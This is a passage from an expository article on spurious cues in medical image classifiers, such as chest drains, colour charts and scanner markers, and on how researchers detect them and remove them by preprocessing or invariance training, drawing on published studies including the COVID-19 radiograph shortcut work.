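# Removing spurious cues from clinical image classifiers: preprocessing before training versus invariance learned during training

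## Spurious cues in clinical images and two places to remove them

A clinical image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole, and estimates the probability that the patient has a given disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of past images with known diagnoses. A recurring fault of these networks is that they rely partly on spurious cues, which are image features that predict the diagnosis in the training data but are not evidence of the disease and may not predict it elsewhere. Much of the literature calls these cues shortcuts. A spurious cue is also an artefact if it is a visible object or mark that is not part of the disease, such as a tube, a ruler or a printed letter.

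Three spurious cues are common in clinical images. The first is the chest drain, a tube used to treat pneumothorax (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro et al., 2019) reports that a drain is visible in 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in a widely used test set. The second is the coloured calibration chart in skin images. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh et al., 2021) reports that, in a large public archive, these charts appear in 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. The third is the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et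 al., 2018) shows that a network can use the token to identify which hospital took the image.

A pneumothorax classifier that relies on the chest drain will do worst on the patients who most need the diagnosis. A patient whose lung has just collapsed has no drain yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

### How standard training picks up a cue

The developer first splits the labelled images into a training set, a tuning set for choosing settings, and a test set that stays out of sight until the end. The network itself has two parts. Its encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the representation, and its last layers, the head, turn the representation into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function then compares the score with the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake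 costs far more than a hesitant one. An optimiser shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over. Writing $f$ for the encoder, $h$ for the head and $\ell$ for the loss, the procedure searches for the $f$ and $h$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

over $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training: it minimises the average training error and takes no measure against spurious cues.

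The formula includes only images and labels, with no information about anatomy, so the network can learn any feature that lowers the average, whatever it depicts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives this missing specification as the first reason why networks learn shortcuts. It adds that networks often rely on the cue over the disease because the cue can be easier to learn and less noisy. Both reasons fit the drain, which is a bright tube with sharp edges, while a small pneumothorax may show only as a faint line.

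Better encoders do not solve this problem. Many developers now take a foundation model, an encoder that someone else has pretrained on a very large collection of images, and train only a new head on top. Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that if the representation encodes the drain and the drain correlates with the label, nothing discourages the head from using it.

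### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, half of them from diseased patients, and a cue that agrees with the label in 95% of the images. The cue points to the correct label in 950 images (the aligned images) and to the wrong label in the other 50 (the misaligned images). Suppose also that a rule uses only this cue and predicts "diseased" whenever it is present. The table shows how the rule performs on the training images and on two test sets of the same size. In the balanced test set, the cue and label are unrelated, and in the inverted test set, the training correlation is reversed.

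| Images | Diseased, cue | Diseased, no cue | Healthy, cue | Healthy, no cue | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| Balanced test | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Inverted test | 25 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

A network that can also read a real sign of disease may still classify images no better than this rule. Suppose it reads the sign correctly 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the cue. The lowest average cross-entropy it can reach is 0.42 from the sign alone, 0.20 from the cue alone and 0.14 from both, so minimising the loss leads to a network that uses both. But when the two disagree, the best estimate gives the cue's answer a probability of 77% and the sign's answer 23%. With the cut-off at one half, the network's yes-or-no answers are therefore the same as the cue-only rule's, and it too is right 5% of the time on the inverted set.

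Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so most studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often written AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly. The cue-only rule has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 on the three sets.

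Rules like this also do well on real data. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its films and the other in 1.2%. When they ranked the films by hospital alone, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.861.

Trained networks usually fall somewhere between the cue-only rule and a sound diagnosis. The closest real counterpart of the 1,000 images is an experiment by Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They selected chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, so that the patient's sex agreed with the label for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in 95% of the training images. Standard training gave an AUROC of 0.79 on the collection's own test set, 0.79 on a balanced one and 0.46 on an inverted one. A network that used only sex would have scored much lower on the inverted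 set, so this one had learned something about the effusion. Still, it did slightly worse than chance there, and this failure was not visible in its scores on the other two test sets.

Other cues bring the network's AUROC closer to zero. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) put a small tag on chest CT slices and tested on slices where the tag appeared only in the opposite class. As the tag became a better predictor in training, the AUROC on this reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for networks pretrained on everyday photographs.

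How much a network relies on a spurious cue depends heavily on how strongly the cue correlates with the label. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added a small square to CheXpert images and measured how much more often the classifier caught the disease in aligned images than in misaligned ones. With standard training, the gap was 0.39 at a correlation of 75%, 0.74 at 85%, 0.91 at 95% and 1.00 when the square predicted the label perfectly. A gap of 1.00 means the network caught the disease in every aligned diseased image and in none of the misaligned ones.

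### Before the encoder, or inside the training loop

An image classifier's encoder turns an image into a representation, and its head turns that representation into a prediction. During training, gradients of the loss update the weights. Preprocessing changes the image before it enters the encoder, while invariance learning changes how the weights are updated.

In non-adaptive preprocessing, the developer chooses an edit to the images before training and does not adjust it in response to what the classifier learns. In the formula above, a fixed function $g$ turns each $x_i$ into $g(x_i)$ and the rest is unchanged. Examples are blacking out everything outside the lungs, or painting skin over a colour chart. If the edit works, the encoder never receives the cue, and the developer can train any network on the edited images. If the edit leaves part of the cue or removes signs of the disease,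 standard training will not correct the error.

Adaptive invariance training leaves the pixels alone. It changes the loss, the sampling of images or the weight updates so that they push the classifier to stop depending on the cue. Many versions fit the pattern

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda R(f,h)$$

where the weights $w_i$ can make misaligned images count for more, the penalty $R$ grows with some measure of dependence on the cue, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the training images the developer will give up to reduce it. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0 brings back standard training. The cue still enters the encoder with every image, in the clinic as well as in training, and the whole remedy rests on the trained weights ignoring it.

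Preprocessing counts as adaptive here only if it adapts to the classifier. Contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), one of the most common preprocessing steps, is therefore non-adaptive despite its name. CLAHE evens out the contrast of an X-ray. As Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe it in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, it cuts the image into small tiles and counts how often each grey level occurs in each tile. It clips the highest counts to avoid amplifying noise, derives a new grey scale for each tile from the result, and blends neighbouring tiles together. These steps adjust to the image but not to the classifier, so the same X-ray comes out the same whichever classifier is used. A separate neural network that outlines the lungs or paints in missing skin is also non-adaptive, however elaborate, as long as its weights stay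 fixed while the classifier trains.

Müller and Berens make nearly the same distinction among methods that alter the data. They separate static methods, such as masking a region, from adaptive ones, which change the data during training. Oversampling the rare misaligned images is a borderline case because a developer can set the sampling rates before training. It belongs with the training remedies because it changes how often an image counts toward the loss without changing the image. A third option is to act after training, as Kina and Petersen do by recalibrating the scores of a finished classifier.

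### Two kinds of invariance

Ideally, adding the cue to an image or removing it, with all else fixed, would not change the prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call this counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Nobody has the same X-ray both with and without the drain, so training methods usually enforce a statistical substitute. Marginal invariance means that the representation is independent of the cue across all images, so seeing the representation doesn't help anyone guess whether the cue is present. Class-conditional invariance requires this independence only among images with the same diagnosis.

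Marginal and class-conditional invariance differ whenever the cue and the disease are correlated. Suppose a representation of the 1,000 images encoded only the correct diagnosis. It would be the same for all 500 diseased images, with or without the cue, and the same for all the healthy ones, so it would be class-conditionally invariant. It would not be marginally invariant, because the cue could be guessed correctly from the diagnosis 95% of the time. A penalty that enforced marginal invariance here would have to remove diagnostic information.

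The choice between the two statistical conditions depends on the causal structure of the data. Veitch and colleagues prove that where the label causes the features, a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the class-conditional one, while some other causal structures call for the marginal one. Their experiments were on text, but diagnosis seems to fit the first case well, since a disease produces its signs in the image. Neither condition guarantees counterfactual invariance, because a classifier can meet either one and still change its answer when someone edits the cue in a particular image.

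### Sorting cues

Juodelyte and colleagues divide cues into those that come from the patient, such as sex or anatomy, and those that come from the surroundings, such as devices, tags and scanner noise. This division helps in listing possible spurious cues, but the choice of remedy depends more on how a cue appears in the image and how it is distributed in the data.

A localised cue, such as a drain, chart or token, stays within a region that someone can outline. A diffuse cue, such as contrast, stain colour or scanner noise, spreads over the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen treat race in chest X-rays as diffuse, so it has no region to cut out. They cite earlier work in which a model could predict race from the histogram of grey levels alone, with all the anatomy removed. Some cues that researchers call local can't be cut out either. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) call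 the magnetic field strength of a breast MRI scanner a global feature and the orientation of the image a local one, but orientation can't be masked.

A single source can also leave both localized and diffuse cues. The metal token identifies the hospital, but when Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 subregions, an average of 35.7 of them could each identify it with at least 95% certainty. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, could not determine whether one scanner's signature was diffuse noise or the letter "R" in the corner of its images. Mapping which parts of an image a network uses may not resolve this kind of uncertainty. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports contributions scattered across many regions of CheXpert images, but cautions that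 pleural effusion also has no fixed location, which could produce a similar scatter.

A localised cue can lie beside the disease or on top of it, which affects how safely it can be removed. A colour chart usually sits near the edge of the photograph, so it can be deleted without altering the mole. A chest drain runs into the space where the air of a pneumothorax collects, so any edit that removes the tube risks altering the evidence of disease. Diffuse cues necessarily overlap the disease.

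Whether a training method can remove a cue also depends on which classes carry it. Drains appear in patients with and without pneumothorax, so all four combinations of cue and disease exist and a training method can learn from the rare ones. Colour charts, however, appear only in benign images, so no sampling scheme can give more weight to malignant moles beside a chart, and class-conditional invariance has no malignant images with a chart to compare with those without. Editing the pixels avoids this problem because it needs no examples of the missing combination.

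All of this assumes that the developer knows about the cue. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell one hospital's emergency department films from its inpatient films with 100% accuracy, but they saw why only after going through the images by hand. The emergency scanners came from another manufacturer, and the archive stored their films with black and white reversed. A developer who knows about a cue may still not know which images contain it. Boland and colleagues note that many remedies require a cue label for every training image, which hospitals with inconsistent records can rarely supply. Automatic labels are an unreliable replacement. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays that an automatic labeller had marked as free of drains and found a drain in three of them.

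## Finding a spurious cue and measuring whether a classifier uses it

The easiest first step in finding an unknown cue is to tabulate every item of metadata against the diagnosis. If one clinic supplied most of the melanomas, the table will show it before any training.

### Searching for candidate cues

An attribute in such a table is only dangerous if a network can also recover it from the pixels. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, therefore give each attribute two scores. The utility of an attribute $A$ is its mutual information with the label $Y$,

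$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Utility is thus the uncertainty about the diagnosis that disappears once the attribute is known. For detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image and compute the mutual information between its guesses and the truth. Where the disease shapes the image, they train a separate network for each diagnosis, because otherwise a network could guess a patient's age simply by recognising a disease of old age.

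This audit used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions. The riskiest attributes were the year of collection and the image's height and width in pixels, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities above 0.86. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was partly detectable (0.42) but had zero utility. Pixel height has no bearing on cancer and probably stands in for the camera or the clinic. The networks could recover it even though every image had been resized to the same dimensions.

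The audit covers only recorded information, which can be incomplete or wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) checked the description field in the files of 22,274 X-rays. The field gave the view direction in only 56.5% of them, and in 2.9% of those, relying on it would have meant treating a side view as a frontal one.

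Metadata rarely records drains, rulers or ink marks, so people have to look for them in the images, though this does not always take a specialist. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022), two data science students with no medical imaging experience learned from published guides what a chest drain looks like. They labelled X-rays independently, discussed their disagreements and discarded any images they could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with drains.

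A small classifier trained on hand-labelled images can label the rest of an archive. Pedersen and colleagues found that drain labels produced this way were wrong in three of five images. The classifier had been trained on 3,709 hand-annotated X-rays, all from patients with pneumothorax, and then labelled X-rays from patients without it. That mismatch may explain some of the errors, since the missed drains were small and near the edge of the image. A detector needs checking on healthy and diseased patients separately, because errors that differ between the two groups distort the correlation the developer wants to measure.

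Automated quality control searches for many candidate cues at once. AutoQC, a pipeline that Selby and colleagues built with X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries, removes printed text, corrects rotation, crops borders and flags suspect images for a radiologist. On X-rays from outside its development data, it removed all text from 88.5%, part of it from 2.3% and none from 0.4%, and the rest had no text. Its quality score caught only 34.0% of the poor images because it missed scratches and missing pixels, though it caught every poor image when those faults were excluded. Those faults still matter because a scratched detector plate at one hospital can become a cue.

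### What heatmaps miss

A developer can also train the classifier first and then make a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the prediction. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two melanoma networks, both with an AUROC of 0.85, and its heatmaps suggest that the dark corners of the photographs influenced one of them. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant region like this is a useful warning, but one that highlights the lesion is much weaker evidence that the network is sound, because the network may be responding to the contrast or sharpness of that region.

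Heatmaps are worst at revealing cues nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training data so that the resulting networks verifiably relied on them. They tested whether heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal the cues to a user who did not know about them. All three were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also wrongly suggested reliance on a spurious cue in networks that did not use one.

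One way to look for an invisible cue is to compare a heatmap for the disease with one for an attribute such as sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes earlier work by the same group in which these heatmaps aligned for Alzheimer's classifiers on brain MRI. The group took this as a sign that the classifiers used sex and race. Another check is to black out the lungs and test whether a network can still predict the lung disease.

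### Readable, encoded, used

A cue can be readable from the image, encoded in the classifier's representation, or used in its prediction. These are separate properties, and each has its own test.

A developer tests whether a cue is readable from the images by training a new network to predict it. To test whether a particular classifier encodes the cue, the developer freezes that classifier's encoder and trains a small new head, called a probe, to predict the cue from the representation. Testing whether the classifier uses the cue requires changing either the cue in the image or its encoding in the network, then checking whether the predictions change. A classifier can use only cues that it encodes, and encode only cues that are in the image, but it need not encode every cue in the image or use every cue it encodes.

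Failure to detect a cue is only weak evidence that it is absent. In the ISIC audit, networks trained to detect the lesion's position on the body reached an F1 score of only 0.29 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but a probe on a larger network trained only to recognise malignancy reached 0.62.

A classifier can encode a cue without using it to make predictions. A 2024 MIT News article, reposted by Everyday AI, reports that the chest X-ray models that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest performance gaps between groups. The models' use of demographic cues could explain this pattern, but so could something else. Finding out requires an experiment that changes how much demographic information the models encode and keeps the rest of the training set-up the same.

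### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, designed an experiment to test whether a classifier uses a shortcut. They mainly studied age. Age is harder to judge than a chest drain because it is a real risk factor for many diseases, so they counted its effect as a shortcut only if it made the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance.

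The test starts with an ordinary classifier, here one for pleural effusion on chest X-rays. A second head on the same encoder learns to predict the patient's age. During training, the gradient from this head is multiplied by a chosen factor before it reaches the encoder. A positive factor pushes the encoder to represent age more strongly, while a negative one (gradient reversal) pushes it to discard age. Brown and colleagues trained five networks with each of 25 factors, producing 125 networks that differed mainly in how much they encoded age.

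They then froze each encoder and trained a probe to predict age from its output. The probe's average error shows how much information about age is left, but interpreting it requires two reference points. Guessing the mean age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4. The probe on the ordinary effusion classifier had an error of 11.9, so that classifier encoded age, though weakly. If the 125 networks do not cover most of the range between the two reference points, the test is unreliable.

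The last step is to measure how unfair each network is and test whether unfairness increases with the amount of age information it encodes. Brown and colleagues fitted separate logistic regressions of the network's yes-or-no answers on age for patients with and without the disease. They call the average absolute slope separation, which is zero if the error rates do not change with age. A separation of 0.01 means the odds of a yes answer change by about 10.5% per decade of life. They excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and computed the rank correlation between the probe's error in predicting age and separation. A negative correlation means that networks encoding more age information are less fair, which suggests they use age as a shortcut.

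The researchers checked the test by removing selected patients from the training data to widen the age gap between diseased and healthy patients in one version and close it in another. They also applied the test to a dermatology classifier's acne predictions.

| Training data | Difference in mean age | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
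| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results were as expected. Balancing the ages removed the sign of a shortcut without lowering the average AUROC, which was 0.883 compared with 0.882 on the original data. On the biased data, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced performance.

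These experiments also show that how well a network encodes age reveals little on its own about how much its performance varies with age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data. These values correspond to performance differences of 1.6% and 47% per decade of age.

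Brown and colleagues present acne as a case where the label correlates strongly with age, the network encodes age and the predictions are unfair, yet a shortcut does not seem to be the main reason. Acne may look different in older patients, or there may be too few older patients for the network to learn from. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast with effusion suggests. The correlation for acne is close to the one for the original effusion data, although the two fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% significance threshold. The test also doesn't estimate how much harm a shortcut does, and it requires the attribute to be recorded for every patient.

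### COVID-19 radiographs

The best-known demonstration of shortcut use in this field is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). In the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way and examined what the networks had learned.

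Their first dataset followed the usual practice of taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The 408 positives came from an online repository, and many had been cropped from figures in scientific papers. The 112,120 negatives came from a single American hospital. Any feature that identified the source therefore also identified the diagnosis. The second dataset seemed less prone to this problem because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested every network on held-out images from both.

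The networks trained on the first dataset did well on test images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, so drawing all the training images from one region had not removed the problem. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it did not help either, which makes it less likely that the drop was due only to different definitions of the disease in the two datasets.

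Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left/right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then tested some of these cues by editing images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to its top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could use the cues, but not how much the cues mattered on average.

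The external test had exposed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn against relying on such tests alone, because the same cue can exist at both hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, and networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam also performed well on images from elsewhere. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the COVID-19 classifiers' performance on the external test too. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance reflected genuine signs of the disease.

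Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that training techniques for reducing spurious associations do not work when the data source matches the diagnosis perfectly. The model then has no images to learn from in which the two differ.

External data are still necessary because a repair that works on the original data can fail elsewhere. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (Yang, 2023) applied five existing remedies to classifiers for four chest diseases and tested the resulting classifiers on data from five outside hospitals. The remedies could close fairness gaps on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to the outside hospitals.

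### Test sets that expose the cue

A more direct test controls how the cue relates to the label, most simply by adding the cue to the test images. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces* (2022) describes two versions of a chest X-ray test set, one with a watermark on all the diseased images and one with the same watermark on all the healthy images. A network that relies on the watermark should do very well on the first and very badly on the second.

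The choice of test images can completely hide a classifier's use of a cue. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, a real sign is correct 85% of the time and a cue is correct 95% of the time. The table gives the AUROC of a classifier that uses only the sign and of one that combines the sign and cue to minimise the training loss.

| Test images | Sign only | Sign and cue |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 0.85 | 0.98 |
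| Balanced | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Inverted | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Aligned images only | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Misaligned images only | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Only images with the cue | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last row matters when reading studies of chest drains. If every image in the test has the cue, it raises all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC does not show that the classifier uses it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared 300 patients without pneumothorax first with patients who had pneumothorax and a drain, and then with patients who had pneumothorax and no drain. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On X-rays from another hospital, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. Pedersen and colleagues found a gap of only 0.03 for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text, but their test set also had many drains among patients without pneumothorax. If they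 ranked patients only against others with the same drain status, the small gap does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains.

Sensitivity at a fixed cut-off avoids this problem. In the worked example, the classifier that uses the cue detects every diseased patient whose image contains the cue and none whose image lacks it. But a gap in sensitivity between these two groups can also arise because the cue makes the disease harder or easier to see. In their 2025 experiments, Boland and colleagues measured the gap for networks trained on clean images, so the networks had no reason to use the cue. With a small square as the cue, the gap was at most 0.06. With noise spread over the whole image, it was 0.13 on chest X-rays and 0.41 on skin images. A gap of that size after a remedy may therefore arise because the noise makes the disease harder to see, and the only way to check is to compare it with the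 gap for a network trained on clean images.

The inverted set also helps to interpret an audit. Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the ISIC images, varied its utility, and measured how far the AUROC fell when they reversed the correlation at test time. At a utility of about 0.05, the value for year and pixel height, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. That drop is a rough upper limit for real attributes, since networks detect them less reliably than an artificial mark, but it shows that an attribute with a utility near zero can still be a serious risk.

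### Editing the cue, and probing for what is left

Balanced and inverted sets give averages over patients. Inserting or removing the cue in a single image comes closer to testing counterfactual invariance, because the patient and the disease stay the same. This test measures the change in the classifier's score or its log-odds. It needs a control, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, because any clumsy edit can change a network's output.

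Removing a cue can also show whether a classifier uses it. Selby and colleagues trained networks to classify the direction of the X-ray beam, some on original images and some on images without text. The networks trained on the originals were significantly less accurate when the test images had no text. Those trained without text did well whether the text in the test images had been painted over or covered with black boxes.

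Probes measure how much information about the cue remains in the representation after a remedy. The result needs reference points like those in shortcut testing. Training and testing the probe separately on diseased and healthy patients is also safer, because the probe then cannot predict the cue from the diagnosis. A linear probe that does no better than chance does not prove that the cue is gone, because a more flexible head might still extract it.

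Probes can also show where in a network a cue first has an effect. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. An easy cue should make the answer settle in an earlier layer. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), they trained one network on clean images and another on images where a red square or a curved line always accompanied one class, then compared the networks' average depths on the same balanced test set. Visually simpler and more complex cues appeared at different depths, and a cue's complexity correlated with how heavily the network relied on it.

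Instead of prediction depth, the 2025 experiments used a probe at each layer to predict the disease, and measured the probe's confidence as the distance of its score from 0.5. Diffuse noise made the networks overconfident in the earliest layers, while squares made them overconfident mainly in the later ones.

The evidence from real cues is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 such probes to MedCLIP's image encoder and found that confidence rose late for pneumothorax patients both with and without drains, so the rise may reflect the disease. For one scanner in their other dataset, confidence rose early, as it would for diffuse noise, but the test set contained only four pneumothorax cases from that scanner. Both methods also work best when compared against a network trained on clean data, which a hospital may be unable to train if a real cue is widespread in its data.

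### Choosing settings without rewarding the shortcut

Every remedy has settings that training does not learn, such as the penalty weight $\lambda$, the learning rate or when to stop. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on a tuning (validation) set. If that set is a random slice of the training data, it contains the same spurious correlation. In the worked example, the classifier that uses the cue scores 0.98 on such a slice and the sound one scores 0.85. A developer who picks the best score will therefore set $\lambda$ close to zero, which switches the remedy off. Preprocessing has the same problem, because the crop that scores best may leave part of the drain in view.

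DeGrave and colleagues kept the training epoch with the highest AUROC on held-out images from the same confounded sources. This suited their aim of reproducing common practice, but it shows how ordinary the mistake is. On a balanced tuning set, the order in the worked example reverses, and the sound classifier scores 0.85 while the other scores 0.68. Boland and colleagues balanced the cue in their tuning data for X-rays and skin images, but left it unbalanced in an experiment on synthetic brain scans to see whether their remedy would work for a developer who has no unbiased data to tune on.

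Balancing requires cue labels and enough misaligned images, which are scarce. A method that needs no cue labels for training may therefore still need them for tuning. A random tuning set of 200 images from the worked example would have about ten misaligned images, five diseased and five healthy, which is too few to compare settings precisely. For colour charts there are no misaligned images, so the developer has to paste charts into photographs of malignant moles or collect new photographs that include both.

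## Masking, cropping and contrast correction before training

In chest X-rays, masking and cropping keep the lungs and delete most of the rest of the image, along with any markers, text or borders there. Developers need to know roughly where disease appears, but not which artefacts the images contain, so these methods require no cue labels or misaligned images. In photographs of moles, they erase the skin around the lesion. Contrast correction targets diffuse cues by keeping the whole image and standardising its grey levels.

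### From an X-ray to a masked image

The pipeline starts with segmentation, in which a separate network outlines the organ. Its output is a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel inside the organ and a 0 for every pixel outside. *CheXmask* (Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues, 2023) provides lung and heart masks for 657,566 X-rays from five public archives, so many developers can skip this step. The network used to make them predicts landmarks along the edges of both organs, and filling in the outlines gives the masks.

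The next step is to check the masks. The usual measure is the Dice score,

$$D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels in the predicted mask and $B$ the set in a correct one. A score of 1 means that the two coincide, and 0 that they do not overlap. Two physicians corrected the masks of 250 X-rays, and the average Dice score for the lungs ranged from 0.949 to 0.982 across the archives. These scores are probably generous, because the physicians moved the network's own landmarks and did not draw new outlines.

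Nobody can correct hundreds of thousands of masks by hand, so Gaggion and colleagues estimated the Dice score of the uncorrected masks using reverse classification accuracy. This method uses one X-ray and its predicted mask as the only example for a new segmentation model, then runs that model on reference X-rays whose correct masks are known. If the predicted mask was good, the new model should do well on the reference set. Users of the collection usually discard masks with an estimated score below 0.7. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, report that 98.8% of the masks for one archive passed. A filter this lenient catches only gross failures. It may also discard X-rays of sick patients more often than those of healthy ones, since fluid, dense lung tissue and medical devices all make the lungs harder to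 outline.

Developers then widen the mask to keep some tissue around the organ. This operation, dilation, adds every pixel within a set distance of the mask, while erosion removes pixels from its edge. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) eroded their masks by 5 pixels, which deletes stray specks, then dilated them by either 15 or 50.

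Finally, the developer blanks out everything beyond the mask or crops the image. For an image $x$ and a mask $m$, the blanked image is

$$x'=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot c,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $c$ is the fill value, usually 0 for black. A crop keeps the smallest rectangle that contains the mask. It removes the corners of an X-ray, where technicians put most markers and text, but it keeps the heart and spine between the lungs and creates no artificial edges inside the picture. Neither edit touches an artefact that lies within the region it keeps, such as a chest drain.

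The clinic has to edit every new image the same way as the training images, because a network trained on masked X-rays has had no training on whole ones.

### Lung masks in the first COVID-19 classifiers

Masking attracted attention early in the pandemic, when researchers were assembling COVID-19 datasets from unrelated sources. For *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues gathered 2,678 X-rays showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal lungs. One online repository supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images, while a different collection supplied 1,000 of the 1,016 normal ones. The team trained three kinds of network on the whole images and again on images masked and then cropped to the lungs.

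Masking lowered the best F1 score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83. The score for other pneumonia fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, and the score for normal lungs stayed at 0.92. Heatmaps of the networks trained on whole images often highlighted the upper corners, where many films carry printed text. Some of that text reads "AP Portable", which refers to a mobile machine used for patients too ill to stand. Teixeira and colleagues therefore regard the lower score as more realistic. That is plausible, but the drop alone does not show whether masking removed a shortcut or real evidence of disease.

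In their second, more informative experiment, they trained networks to identify the source of an X-ray instead of the disease. Masking cut the F1 score from 0.93 to 0.78, so it removed much of the information about the source but also left much of it. Some of what remained may be legitimate, because in these data a network that recognises COVID-19 can predict the repository from the diagnosis. The rest is presumably in the contrast and texture of the lungs themselves, since Zech and colleagues found that most small patches of an X-ray identify its hospital.

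They also trained on COVID-19 images from one source and tested on those from others, getting an average F1 of 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.9. These results are respectable for new sources, but one collection supplied healthy and pneumonia cases to both the training and test sets. They ran this test only on masked images, so it doesn't show whether masking improved performance on new sources.

### Race prediction after masking, cropping and CLAHE

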